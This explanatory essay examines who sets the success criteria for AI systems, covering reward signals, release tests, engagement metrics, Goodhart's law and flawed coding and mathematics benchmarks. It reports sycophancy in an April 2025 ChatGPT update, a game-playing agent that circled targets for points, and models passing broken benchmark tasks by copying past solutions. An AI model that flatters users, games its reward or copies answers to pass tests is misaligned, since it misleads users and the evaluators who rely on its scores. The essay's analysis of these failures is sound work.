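# Who Sets the Success Criteria for Deployed AI Systems

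## What a success criterion is and where it enters an AI system

A success criterion is the measure by which somebody judges an AI system's output, version or deployment good enough to reinforce, ship, buy or keep. Companies that build AI systems, such as OpenAI with its chatbot ChatGPT, apply such criteria when they train a model to give more of the answers that score well, and again when they choose which version to release. Other organisations apply them when they decide whether to buy the system and, from time to time, whether to keep it. When people call a chatbot's answer good, one can therefore ask who decided what "good" means.

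Usually several people set the success criteria for an AI system, at different times and for different reasons. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to lend his savings to his brother. During training, a paid rater compared two answers to a similar question and preferred the warmer one. The man clicks the thumbs-up button. The product team can see that he came back the next day, and the finance department can see that he now pays for a subscription. Nobody at the company measures whether, a year later, his brother has repaid him or the two no longer speak.

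### Proxies, flourishing and warranted trust

Thumbs ratings, return visits and test scores are proxies, measurable quantities that people use in place of what they actually want. Using a proxy is reasonable if it stays close to the real aim, since a developer that updates its model every few months cannot wait a year to learn how each loan turned out. But checking whether it has stayed close requires some account of that aim. For chatbots, the two most important aims are that users' lives go well and that users rely on the system only as much as is warranted.

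The word "flourishing" covers the first aim. *On the promotion of human flourishing* (VanderWeele, 2017) describes it as "a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good". People disagree about what such a life contains, so VanderWeele chooses five domains that nearly everyone wants and generally values for their own sake: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, purpose, good character, and close relationships. A longer version of his measure adds financial and material stability, which helps sustain the other goods. Satisfaction is only part of flourishing. VanderWeele points out that a person may be content with life yet depend entirely on narcotics or have no meaningful relationships. A thumbs-up captures at most a person's satisfaction at that moment.

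In *The Global Flourishing Study*, a survey of more than 200,000 people in 22 countries, VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) define flourishing less strictly, as the "relative attainment" of such a state, and include the contexts in which a person lives. Their index has twelve questions, each answered on a scale from 0 to 10, such as how content people are with their friendships and how often they worry about monthly expenses. They concede that no assessment will ever measure the whole of flourishing, so their index is also a proxy, though a far broader one than a click.

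Agreeing on flourishing as the aim also doesn't settle what to measure. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) turned VanderWeele's domains into a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. They added faith and spirituality as a seventh dimension, although VanderWeele treats religious community as a pathway to flourishing rather than a component of it. They combined the dimensions with a geometric mean, so one very low score lowers the total more than it would in an ordinary average. The best of 28 models scored 72 out of 100. A different team could start from the same definition, drop the seventh dimension and take an ordinary average of the rest, and might well rank the models differently. Both teams would be grading what a model writes about money or friendship rather than what happens to the reader's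 money and friends.

The second aim is warranted trust, which is reliance on a system that its actual reliability and honesty justify. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines it by its cause. Trust always concerns a particular expectation, which the paper calls a contract, such as that the model will answer correctly. The trust is warranted if the model's ability to meet that expectation produces it. In the paper's example, a company with a large budget tends to build both a polished interface and an accurate model. A user who trusts the model because of the interface would keep trusting it if somebody secretly made the model worse, so that trust is unwarranted even while the model is good. Researchers can test for this by measuring users' trust before and after making the model worse or better. The size of the change indicates how much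 of the trust was warranted. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) uses the same distinction to conclude that trust can be at an appropriate level without being warranted.

Few users can inspect a model's reasoning, so they judge it by its record or by the tests it has passed. Jacovi and colleagues observe that this kind of trust is essentially trust in the evaluation scheme. A user who relies on a chatbot because it did well in testing therefore depends on whoever chose the tests.

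### From fine-tuning to release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) explains how the company updates ChatGPT. OpenAI published it after withdrawing an April update to GPT-4o that had made the chatbot markedly sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with and flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It covers one company's practice at one time, but the sequence it describes is common among chatbot developers.

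Engineers start from a base model that has learned to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. At this stage the success criterion is contained in the examples, which somebody judged worth copying, rather than in a score.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the training process rates them with reward signals, the numbers that tell training which outputs to make more likely. OpenAI uses several at once. It lists among its considerations whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The post gives neither the weights nor the exact way in which OpenAI combines the signals, but the simplest form would be a weighted sum:

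$$R(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y) + \dots + w_n r_n(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, each $r$ a signal and each $w$ its weight. An engineer who changes a weight changes what counts as a good answer from the model, even if the raters' instructions stay the same.

Once training has produced a candidate model, developers use the criteria to decide whether to deploy it. OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and calls them a proxy for how useful the model is to its users. Experienced staff then talk to the model in what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". This check is partly a matter of taste, because the testers ask whether the model feels helpful and respectful.

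Safety tests come next, and failing some of them stops a release. In spring 2025, OpenAI's blocking evaluations dealt mostly with direct harm that a malicious user might cause. The company also tested for deception and hallucination (confident false statements), but used those results more to track progress than to block a launch. For its most advanced models, it added checks for severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

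A candidate that gets this far goes to a small share of users in an A/B test, which gives random groups different versions and compares their behaviour. OpenAI looks at thumbs up and down, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. Whoever then decides whether to release the candidate applies a further criterion, which determines what evidence prevails when the evidence conflicts. In April 2025, OpenAI let users' favourable signals outweigh the unease of some expert testers.

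A success criterion built into the reward signal during training shapes how the model answers everyone, while a release test can only be used to accept or reject the model that training produced. A good test for sycophancy will therefore identify a sycophantic model but won't produce an honest one to replace it.

### Purchase and continued operation

After release, vendors and deployers add their own measures. A vendor sells a finished AI product, and a deployer buys it and uses it on customers, patients or staff. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. It drew on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners behind 86 systems in live or pilot use. Of those who gave reasons for deploying an agent, 80% named higher productivity, 72% fewer hours of human work, and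 12% lower risk. The researchers connect this with ease of measurement, because a team can time a task with and without the agent, whereas a reduction in risk takes longer to show. Teams' reasons for deploying an agent therefore depend partly on which benefits they can measure.

Fourteen of the 20 teams used a developer's model without further training, so they inherited whatever the developer had rewarded. Fifteen had no benchmark set of their own and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. The sample leans towards the researchers' professional contacts and dates from April to November 2025, so the figures are better evidence of how such teams think than of how common each practice is.

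Buyers of finished products often adopt the vendor's measure of success. Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, has charged $0.99 for each "resolution". Under Fin's pricing terms, a resolution occurs when the customer confirms that the last answer was satisfactory or leaves without asking for more help, so someone who gives up and closes the window can count as a success. The buyer's forecast may also be incomplete. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (2025) argues that projections of return based only on speed or accuracy leave out the cost of human oversight and the time staff need to adapt.

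Once a product is in use, the criterion is whether people keep using it and whether the deployer keeps paying for it. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) notes that an agent can pass every benchmark and still lose its intended users. Monitoring software will then show that use has fallen, but not why. Developers and deployers can also disagree about what counts as an improvement. Pan and colleagues found teams that kept old models running beside new ones, because an upgrade can break a workflow that engineers had fitted to the old model's behavior.

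### Who supplies the measures

The table lists the main groups. In it, "public rankings" are websites where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for one, and "data suppliers" are companies that sell human ratings, scoring guides or training tasks to AI developers.

| Actor | Measure supplied | Stage at which it acts | What the actor is paid or praised for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark authors | Score on a fixed set of tasks | Offline tests; purchase | Publication, citations, use of the test by developers |
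| Voters on public rankings | Preference between two answers | Choice of version; publicity at release | Usually nothing beyond free use of the models |
| Raters and data suppliers | Example answers, ratings, scoring guides | Fine-tuning; reinforcement learning | Hours worked, tasks completed, contracts delivered |
| Growth teams | Return visits, daily use, A/B results | A/B tests; release; operation | Growth in users and subscriptions |
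| Managers who set release dates | A date, and a list of tests that can delay it | Safety tests; release | Launching on time and ahead of competitors |
| Vendors and deployers | Resolved cases, hours saved, renewals | Purchase; operation | Sales for the vendor, lower costs for the deployer |

The last column describes the usual arrangement, but individuals depart from it. A rater paid by the task, for example, may care a good deal about accuracy. The column still helps explain why a measure can persist after people notice its faults, since most of these actors would not be paid more for a better measure of users' lives.

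### Stated goals and operative criteria

Companies also publish stated goals, such as mission statements and behaviour specifications, which set out how a developer's models should behave. A criterion is operative when it changes a weight in training, a decision to launch or a payment. The way to distinguish the two is to ask what happens when the system fails by that measure. Avoiding sycophancy, for example, was only a stated goal for OpenAI at the point of release. Its specification discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but OpenAI acknowledges that none of its pre-release evaluations specifically tracked it.

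A single document can contain both kinds. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says that it does not aim to hold users' attention and cares more about whether they leave having done what they came for. It also says that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is useful, and that it expects people whom ChatGPT really helps to subscribe. Citing four employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that, two months after OpenAI published that text, the head of ChatGPT sent staff a message linking to a memo of goals. One goal was to raise daily active users, the number of people who use the product on a given day, by 5% before the end of the year.

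These aims need not conflict, because people come back to things that help them. But people also come back to things that flatter them, and a count of returns can't separate the two. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview reported by 404 Media that the company forgoes many things that would bring faster growth or more time in ChatGPT, because its long-term incentive is to stay aligned with its users. If that is right, the stated goal is also operative, because it limits what the company will build. Outsiders can hardly check this, since they can't see which features the company chose not to build.

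A stated goal takes effect when somebody builds a test for it and lets the result influence decisions. After the April episode, OpenAI committed to treating behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch. It also worked with more than 90 physicians to write rubrics for long and difficult conversations. A rubric is a written list of weighted points that a grader (a person, program or model) checks for in an answer.

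### An objective that nobody chose

In the procedure that OpenAI describes, staff test many small adjustments to training independently and then combine them into one updated model. Each adjustment has an owner and a reason, but the overall objective results from all the adjustments together rather than from one person's choice.

Adding reward signals together can produce a result that no team expected. In an invented example, a model can give a blunt, accurate answer or a flattering one. The original reward signal scores the blunt answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. One team adds a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which scores them 0.4 and 0.7. Another team adds a signal for pleasant tone, which scores them 0.3 and 0.7. Each new signal has a weight of 0.5.

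| Signals in use (invented figures) | Accurate answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Original and thumbs | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Original and tone | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| All three | 1.15 | 1.20 |

Each team tests its own change, finds that the accurate answer still scores higher than the flattering one, and approves the change. Together, the two changes make training favour flattery, which neither team wanted. In its early assessment of the April 2025 update, OpenAI similarly said that changes that had each looked beneficial may together have weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

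The people who set these criteria are even less connected when they work at different companies. A benchmark's author does not know how much weight a developer will give to the score, and the developer may never see the contract under which a vendor earns money per resolved case. People are still responsible, because somebody approved each launch and signed each contract. OpenAI accepts that interpreting user feedback correctly was its job.

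One response is to choose the overall objective deliberately. In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) argue that most AI systems now optimise narrow proxies such as adoption, engagement and financial return, and that flourishing should become a primary success criterion. They would judge a system by how much it adds to flourishing compared with what would have happened without it, relative to its costs and risks. They have not yet tested the framework in a field trial, and they do not offer it as a ready-made reward function. They also leave the weights in their formula to public or institutional choice, so somebody would have to decide how much a gain in health counts against a loss in friendship.

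## Why optimising an incomplete measure can make the result worse

A success criterion can leave something out and still be useful. A thumbs-up gives a developer no information about a user's life a year later, but the developer could raise ratings without doing harm if the long-run effects of its answers stayed the same. Problems arise when the developer optimises, searching for whatever scores highest. A developer that trains a model hard to raise a score will tend to sacrifice things the score leaves out, often without knowing it.

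### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now usually shorten Goodhart's law to "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this happens. They call something a Goodhart effect only when optimisation breaks the statistical link between the measure (the "metric") and what people really want (the "goal"), so a measure that was useless from the start doesn't count.

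The regressional variant requires only random error. Suppose a developer scores fifty versions of a model on a short test and keeps the best. The winner is probably good but probably also lucky, so it will do less well in use than its score suggested. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, treats it as the easiest variant to deal with, because a statistician can estimate the luck and lower the scores accordingly. If the errors are small and well behaved, the top scorer is still the best choice, so the developer is disappointed but no worse off.

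In the extremal variant, the metric is correlated with the goal over the usual range but not outside it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it earned. A player trying to win picks up points on the way to the finish, but the system found that it could score highly by circling a few targets and never finishing. Records of ordinary races might not have revealed the problem, since people who want to win don't steer like that.

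The causal variant occurs when a developer optimises something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model (a program trained to predict ratings) may score longer answers higher. Training a system to maximise that score then produces longer answers that are no better.

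In the adversarial variant, someone with different goals responds to the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the supposedly historical story of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them for the money. In an invented AI example, a vendor earns a fee whenever a customer asks for nothing further, so it hides the button for reaching a human. The AI system can also manipulate the metric. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models in its experiments too weak to do this and warned that its results might not hold once models could.

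The variants call for different remedies. A longer test reduces the part that luck plays, for example, but does nothing about the hidden button.

### Ten units of effort

Optimising an incomplete metric can do harm even when nobody cheats and the metric contains no error. In an invented example, a team has ten units of effort to split between immediate approval, $a$, and long-run benefit, $b$. The user's true value is

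$$V = \sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$$

Because of the square roots, each further unit of effort on either side adds less than the one before, so an even split is best and gives a value of 4.47. The table shows what happens when the team maximises something other than $V$, with changes given relative to the even split.

| Metric the team maximises (invented) | Best split of effort | Change in metric | True value | Change in true value |
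|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$ | 5 and 5 | none | 4.47 | none |
| $\sqrt{a} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{b}$ | 8 and 2 | +5% | 4.24 | −5% |
| $\sqrt{a}$ alone | 10 and 0 | +41% | 3.16 | −29% |

A team using the third metric sees its metric rise by 41% while the benefit to its users falls by 29%. With the second metric, the team shifts effort towards approval only until another unit of effort would raise the metric equally whether it went to approval or to long-run benefit, which happens when $a$ is four times $b$. Giving long-run benefit half its proper weight therefore avoids more than four fifths of the loss. A team that can measure long-run benefit only roughly should probably still include it.

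The result depends on the square roots. If the true value were $a + b$, so that a unit of approval could always replace a unit of benefit, the third metric would do no harm. Leaving something out of a metric does harm when people need some of each thing and more of one can't make up for a lack of another. VanderWeele's account of flourishing, in which health and close relationships are both ends in themselves, suggests that users have needs of this kind.

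### Measured and unmeasured work

Economists have studied the same problem in employment contracts. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even where they could measure and reward output. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to focus on the narrow skills tested.

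In the simplest version of the model, a worker has two tasks and the employer can measure only the first, with some random error. The employer pays a base wage plus a bonus that rises in a straight line with measured performance. The best rate for that bonus is

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. $C_{12}$ is how much effort on the measured task makes effort on the other task harder for the worker, while $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are how quickly each task gets harder as the worker does more of it. $r$ is the worker's dislike of risk, and $\sigma^2$ is the size of the measurement error. If the tasks compete for the worker's attention, $C_{12}$ is positive and the best bonus shrinks, and can even become negative. If doing one task makes the other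 easier, $C_{12}$ is negative and the employer should pay a larger bonus. The harm from a partial measure therefore depends on whether the measured and unmeasured work compete.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which a bonus is never worth paying. A homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether he finishes on time but not his care or courtesy. The contractor has to divide his attention among all three, and the job is worthless without some care. Among contracts that pay a fixed sum plus a bonus for punctuality, the best one sets the bonus at zero, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. Any bonus, however small, would lead him to put all his attention into finishing on time.

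Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to AI. The designers of a self-driving car can easily reward it for arriving quickly, but have trouble rewarding it for letting other drivers merge. The designers may need to weaken the reward for speed so that the much less reliable reward for cooperation has its full effect, and in some cases they should leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward.

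The analogy is weaker in one respect. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people take some pleasure in work up to a limit, so a teacher on a fixed wage still teaches. If a developer removes a reward from an AI system's training, the system falls back on whatever behaviour its earlier training produced, so dropping a bad metric helps only if that behaviour was already decent.

### How far the loss can go

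In the ten-unit example, users can lose at most 29%, because effort on long-run benefit can't fall below zero. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers worlds in which what the measure omits can fall much further. A person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and would like more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. She gives an AI system an objective that covers only some of them, and the system keeps raising that objective as far as the limits allow.

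If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on something in its objective, so the process would not have settled.

An omitted attribute's lowest possible value may be tolerable, so the theorem about serious loss needs two further conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when gains in each attribute become less and less worthwhile compared with the resources they use. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, given the first condition, full optimisation will take the person below any given level of utility, however low, if the omitted attribute's minimum is low enough. This is true whichever attributes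 the objective includes and whichever algorithm the system uses.

A system that recommends posts or videos illustrates this. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They put only the first two into the objective, since community well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimises this objective, total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it began. The same eventually happens with every other pair of attributes in the objective.

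The theorem concerns what happens in the limit and doesn't establish when harm begins, so a developer that stops optimising early may stop while users are still gaining. It is still a reason to ask how bad the omitted outcome can get. The loss can be as small as an evening wasted on a chatbot, or it can far exceed the value of a pleasant answer, as it could for a man who lends his brother his savings on a chatbot's advice.

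### Why the gaps remain

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that nobody can write a complete objective, and support this by comparing reward functions with contracts. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. People leave gaps in contracts because they can't foresee everything, because careful drafting costs money, and because a court couldn't verify some of the facts that matter. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more. Each reason has a counterpart in AI. For instance, engineers don't yet know how to turn some qualities into a training signal, just as a court can't verify some facts. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

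Incomplete contracts work fairly well because law and custom fill the gaps. If someone hires a woman to carry boxes across a room and a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows she could lose money, her job or her reputation if she broke it. A robot whose reward covers only boxes would knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need a similar way to consult norms outside their reward.

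The argument rests on an analogy and predates today's chatbots. A language model trained on human writing can explain why one shouldn't break the vase, but whether it acts accordingly still depends on what its training rewarded. The right norm also varies with the situation. If the boxes hold medical equipment for badly injured patients, the vase hardly matters, unless it is sacred to those patients. When an objective is incomplete, somebody has to choose whose norms fill the gap, so whoever interprets the objective makes part of the decision.

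### Users who regret what they choose

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how a company that watches what users do and gives them more of it can still fail them, even when it cares only about their welfare. They compare the company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied the bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping he would take it away.

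In their model a user views items such as posts or videos one at a time. After each item, an impulsive side of the user goes straight on to the next with probability $p$, which the paper calls the "moreishness" of the content. Otherwise a reflective side decides whether to stay. After each item there is a probability $q$ that the reflective side still wants more. An item that it wants is worth $\bar v$ on average, and the time each item takes would be worth $W$ elsewhere. If the user visits at all, the expected number of items, $T$, and the expected net value of the visit, $S$, are

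$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers those that came after he wanted to stop. The next table uses invented figures, with $\bar v = 2$ and $W = 1$.

| Design (invented figures) | $p$ | $q$ | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
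| Useful for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to put down | 5/6 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |

Both changes double the time spent, so an experiment that counts items would rate them equally, even though one doubles the user's benefit and the other reduces it to zero. If $p$ rises any further, the user expects to lose by visiting and stops coming, so the company sees use climb steadily and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can vary only moreishness, the design that maximises engagement gives the user a net value of exactly zero.

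Engagement can also mislead when users aren't acting on impulse, because it can rise when content takes longer to deliver what they came for. For example, users might have to watch a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. A chatbot that spreads an answer over five replies would raise engagement in the same way.

The model was built for content feeds, but there is some evidence that chatbots can produce a similar split. In a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), which Ruan and colleagues describe, people given a more sycophantic chatbot were more likely to return to it and less satisfied with their in-person social contact.

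Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective side's preferences as the user's real ones, which is open to dispute. Someone who spends an evening on silly videos may be wrong to regret it the next morning. The researchers also assume that the content doesn't change the user over time, which leaves out part of what people mean by addiction.

### When a proxy does little harm

Proxies sometimes fail in practice. Users' ratings favoured a flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025, a customer who gave up can count as a success under Fin's pricing terms, and models can fit test questions so closely that they do worse on new ones. But people remember these cases because something went wrong, so these examples give little idea of how often proxies work well.

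A close correlation between metric and goal helps if it holds among the highest scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a metric that equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal bell curve, Goodhart's law is very weak. Huge errors are more common under a power law, and if the errors follow one with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation turns negative among the top scores. Selecting more strongly for high scores then makes the result worse. Checking that ratings match real benefit on ordinary answers therefore doesn't show that they match on the answers training will favour.

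The kind of product matters too. Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement is a good guide if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. If $p$ is never above $\alpha$ and the value per item always lies within $\beta$ of some figure $v_0$, then maximising engagement costs the user at most

$$2\beta\,T^{*} + \frac{\alpha\,(v_0+\beta)}{1-\alpha}$$

where $T^{*}$ is the number of items viewed under the design that is best for the user. This is close to zero when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are. A tool that converts file formats probably meets these conditions, and a chatbot companion probably doesn't.

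Weak optimisation also limits the damage. In the ten-unit example, moving one unit from long-run benefit to approval raises the approval metric by almost 10% and makes the user about half of one per cent worse off. Moving the fifth and last unit causes nearly two thirds of the total loss. *Embedded Agency* argues more generally that typical outputs avoid the extremal variant, while optimising too hard leads outside the range where anyone observed the correlation. But a company whose rivals compete on the same metric has a reason to move the last unit as well.

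Another safeguard is to change the metric before it does harm. If the team in the example starts with two units on approval and eight on benefit, raising approval alone is good for users until the split is even. If the team changes the metric at that point, it keeps the gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this for a person who updates the objective at regular intervals to include whatever currently matters most to her, relative to the resources it uses. She is sure to gain as long as the system wastes nothing and her updates are frequent enough for how fast it changes the world. If the system might waste resources, the only strategy that guarantees she won't lose is to switch it off at once.

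Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's solution assumes that the person setting the objective can see the omitted attributes even though she can't include them all. A manager of a customer-service agent is roughly in this position, because he can read transcripts every week and notice customers giving up. The staff of a chatbot company can't watch a user's friendships fade, and they may have released several new versions before a yearly survey detects it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if a system leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, all gains on its metric are real gains. They concede that such a system is hard to build when the list of omitted attributes is long and partly unknown.

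Defenders of a flawed metric can also argue that users may get less than they could have had and still be better off than they would be without the product. Suppose an older product had only four units of effort and split them evenly between approval and long-run benefit, for a true value of 2.83. A new product with ten units, all devoted to approval, gives 3.16, so users are 12% better off despite the bad metric. The defence works here because neglecting long-run benefit can't take it below zero. It fails under the conditions of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, where full optimisation eventually leaves people worse off than they were at the start.

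### What judgement costs

If metrics are misleading, a company could let experienced people decide instead. OpenAI's expert testers felt uneasy about the April 2025 update even though the ratings showed no problem. But a single case chosen with hindsight can't show how often such unease is justified, or how many good releases it would have delayed.

Judgement is also slow and hard to check. Testers can read only a tiny share of a popular chatbot's conversations, and two careful testers may disagree. Outsiders can't check someone's impression that a model feels wrong the way they can rerun a benchmark and argue about its questions. An executive who wants to launch can dismiss that impression more easily than a failed test.

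Economic theory suggests further drawbacks. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a fixed wage protects unmeasured work, but the employer loses the extra effort that a bonus would have produced. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a model by Aghion and Tirole in which an agent has less reason to learn about a problem if an informed superior may overrule him. Similarly, a product team has less reason to study a problem carefully if a reviewer can overrule its findings on a hunch.

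Judgement can't simply replace measurement, because much of what goes into a reward signal is already judgement. When a rater prefers one answer to another, the developer turns her judgement into a number. Once training optimises for her approval, her judgement becomes a metric and Goodhart's law applies to it. A wise reviewer who reads a few answers outside the training process may catch flattery, but using the same reviewer's ratings as rewards could teach the model to flatter more skilfully.

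Holmstrom and Milgrom advise employers to give one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest, with weaker incentives. By analogy, a developer could reward a model strongly for code that passes its tests, and rely on light training and human review for advice about family quarrels. This is harder with a general-purpose chatbot, because the same model writes the code and gives the advice.

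## Benchmark authors and the choices inside a test score

Even a seemingly simple measure, such as whether code passes its tests, depends on someone's choice of tests. Every benchmark's authors choose the tasks, supply the reference answers that a grader treats as correct, and set a scoring rule. Whoever runs the benchmark also needs a harness, the software around a model during a test, which sets the model's tools, memory and number of attempts. Someone then combines the results into one number. At any of these steps, someone else could reasonably have chosen differently and published a different score for the same model.

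### Choosing the tasks

Benchmark authors like tasks that a computer can grade. SWE-bench, a coding benchmark released in 2023, takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It uses reports of bugs and missing features from 12 open-source projects, along with the changes that resolved them. A model receives a report and the code from before the change, and writes its own solution without seeing the tests used to grade it. It passes if the tests that came with the original change now succeed and the project's older tests still do.

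The programmers on those projects had already done most of the work of making a test, so the tasks took little effort to collect. But the method covers only jobs that somebody finished and wrote tests for. A model gets no credit for talking a client out of a feature, even when a good engineer would have done so.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, has a similar limit. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a model must submit each answer as a short program that returns a number or another mathematical object. This makes grading automatic but excludes problems whose solution is a proof or a useful new definition.

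For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in research, product development or policy, or had decided against using them. Interviewees repeatedly complained that public benchmarks did not test the uses they had in mind. One software developer found many questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, irrelevant and some wrong. A PhD student working on medical AI found that multiple-choice scores did not reflect how models performed in the clinic. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure.

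Benchmarks suit some products better than others. Participants who built speech recognition systems were fairly satisfied with their benchmarks, because the share of words a system gets wrong is close to what its users care about.

### Writing the reference answers

A well-chosen task can still have a bad answer key. In 2024 OpenAI tried to clean up SWE-bench by having software engineers review 1,699 of its problems, with three engineers reviewing each one. It kept 500 and called them SWE-bench Verified, and scores on that set became a standard part of launch announcements.

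OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how many faults survived that review. Engineers examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts and found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set). Because OpenAI looked only at problems a model tended to fail, it would have missed most tests that are too easy to pass.

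The most common fault was a test that required a detail of the original programmer's solution that the model had no way of knowing. One task is to make a diagram-drawing program take account of type hints, which are notes in code about the kind of data it handles. The tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the original programmer happened to choose and that the task description never mentions, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another task, the original change fixed three bugs and the tests check all three, but the description mentions only one.

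A model can pass such tests if it has seen the answer before. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some tasks or of the original fixes, which indicates that their training data included this material. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected this exposure, so it stopped reporting them and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks.

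Later in 2026 it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used an automatic filter to pick out 286 suspect tasks for closer review. The number judged broken depended on who reviewed them. AI agents working with a researcher counted 200, while experienced engineers, five to a task, counted 249.

Leading models had meanwhile passed 80.3% of those 731 tasks. That is higher than the share of sound tasks on either count, so the models must have passed some broken ones. A model can pass a broken task if the tests check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. It can also pass by copying a solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models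 took solutions from the projects' own records of past changes.

Specialists make mistakes in answer keys too. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, but in May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The next month Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours and the hardest take days, so checking them thoroughly takes a lot of expert time.

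### What a wrong answer costs

The scoring rule determines whether a model should guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student taking that exam should never leave a blank, and a model trained to do well on such exams will tend to bluff.

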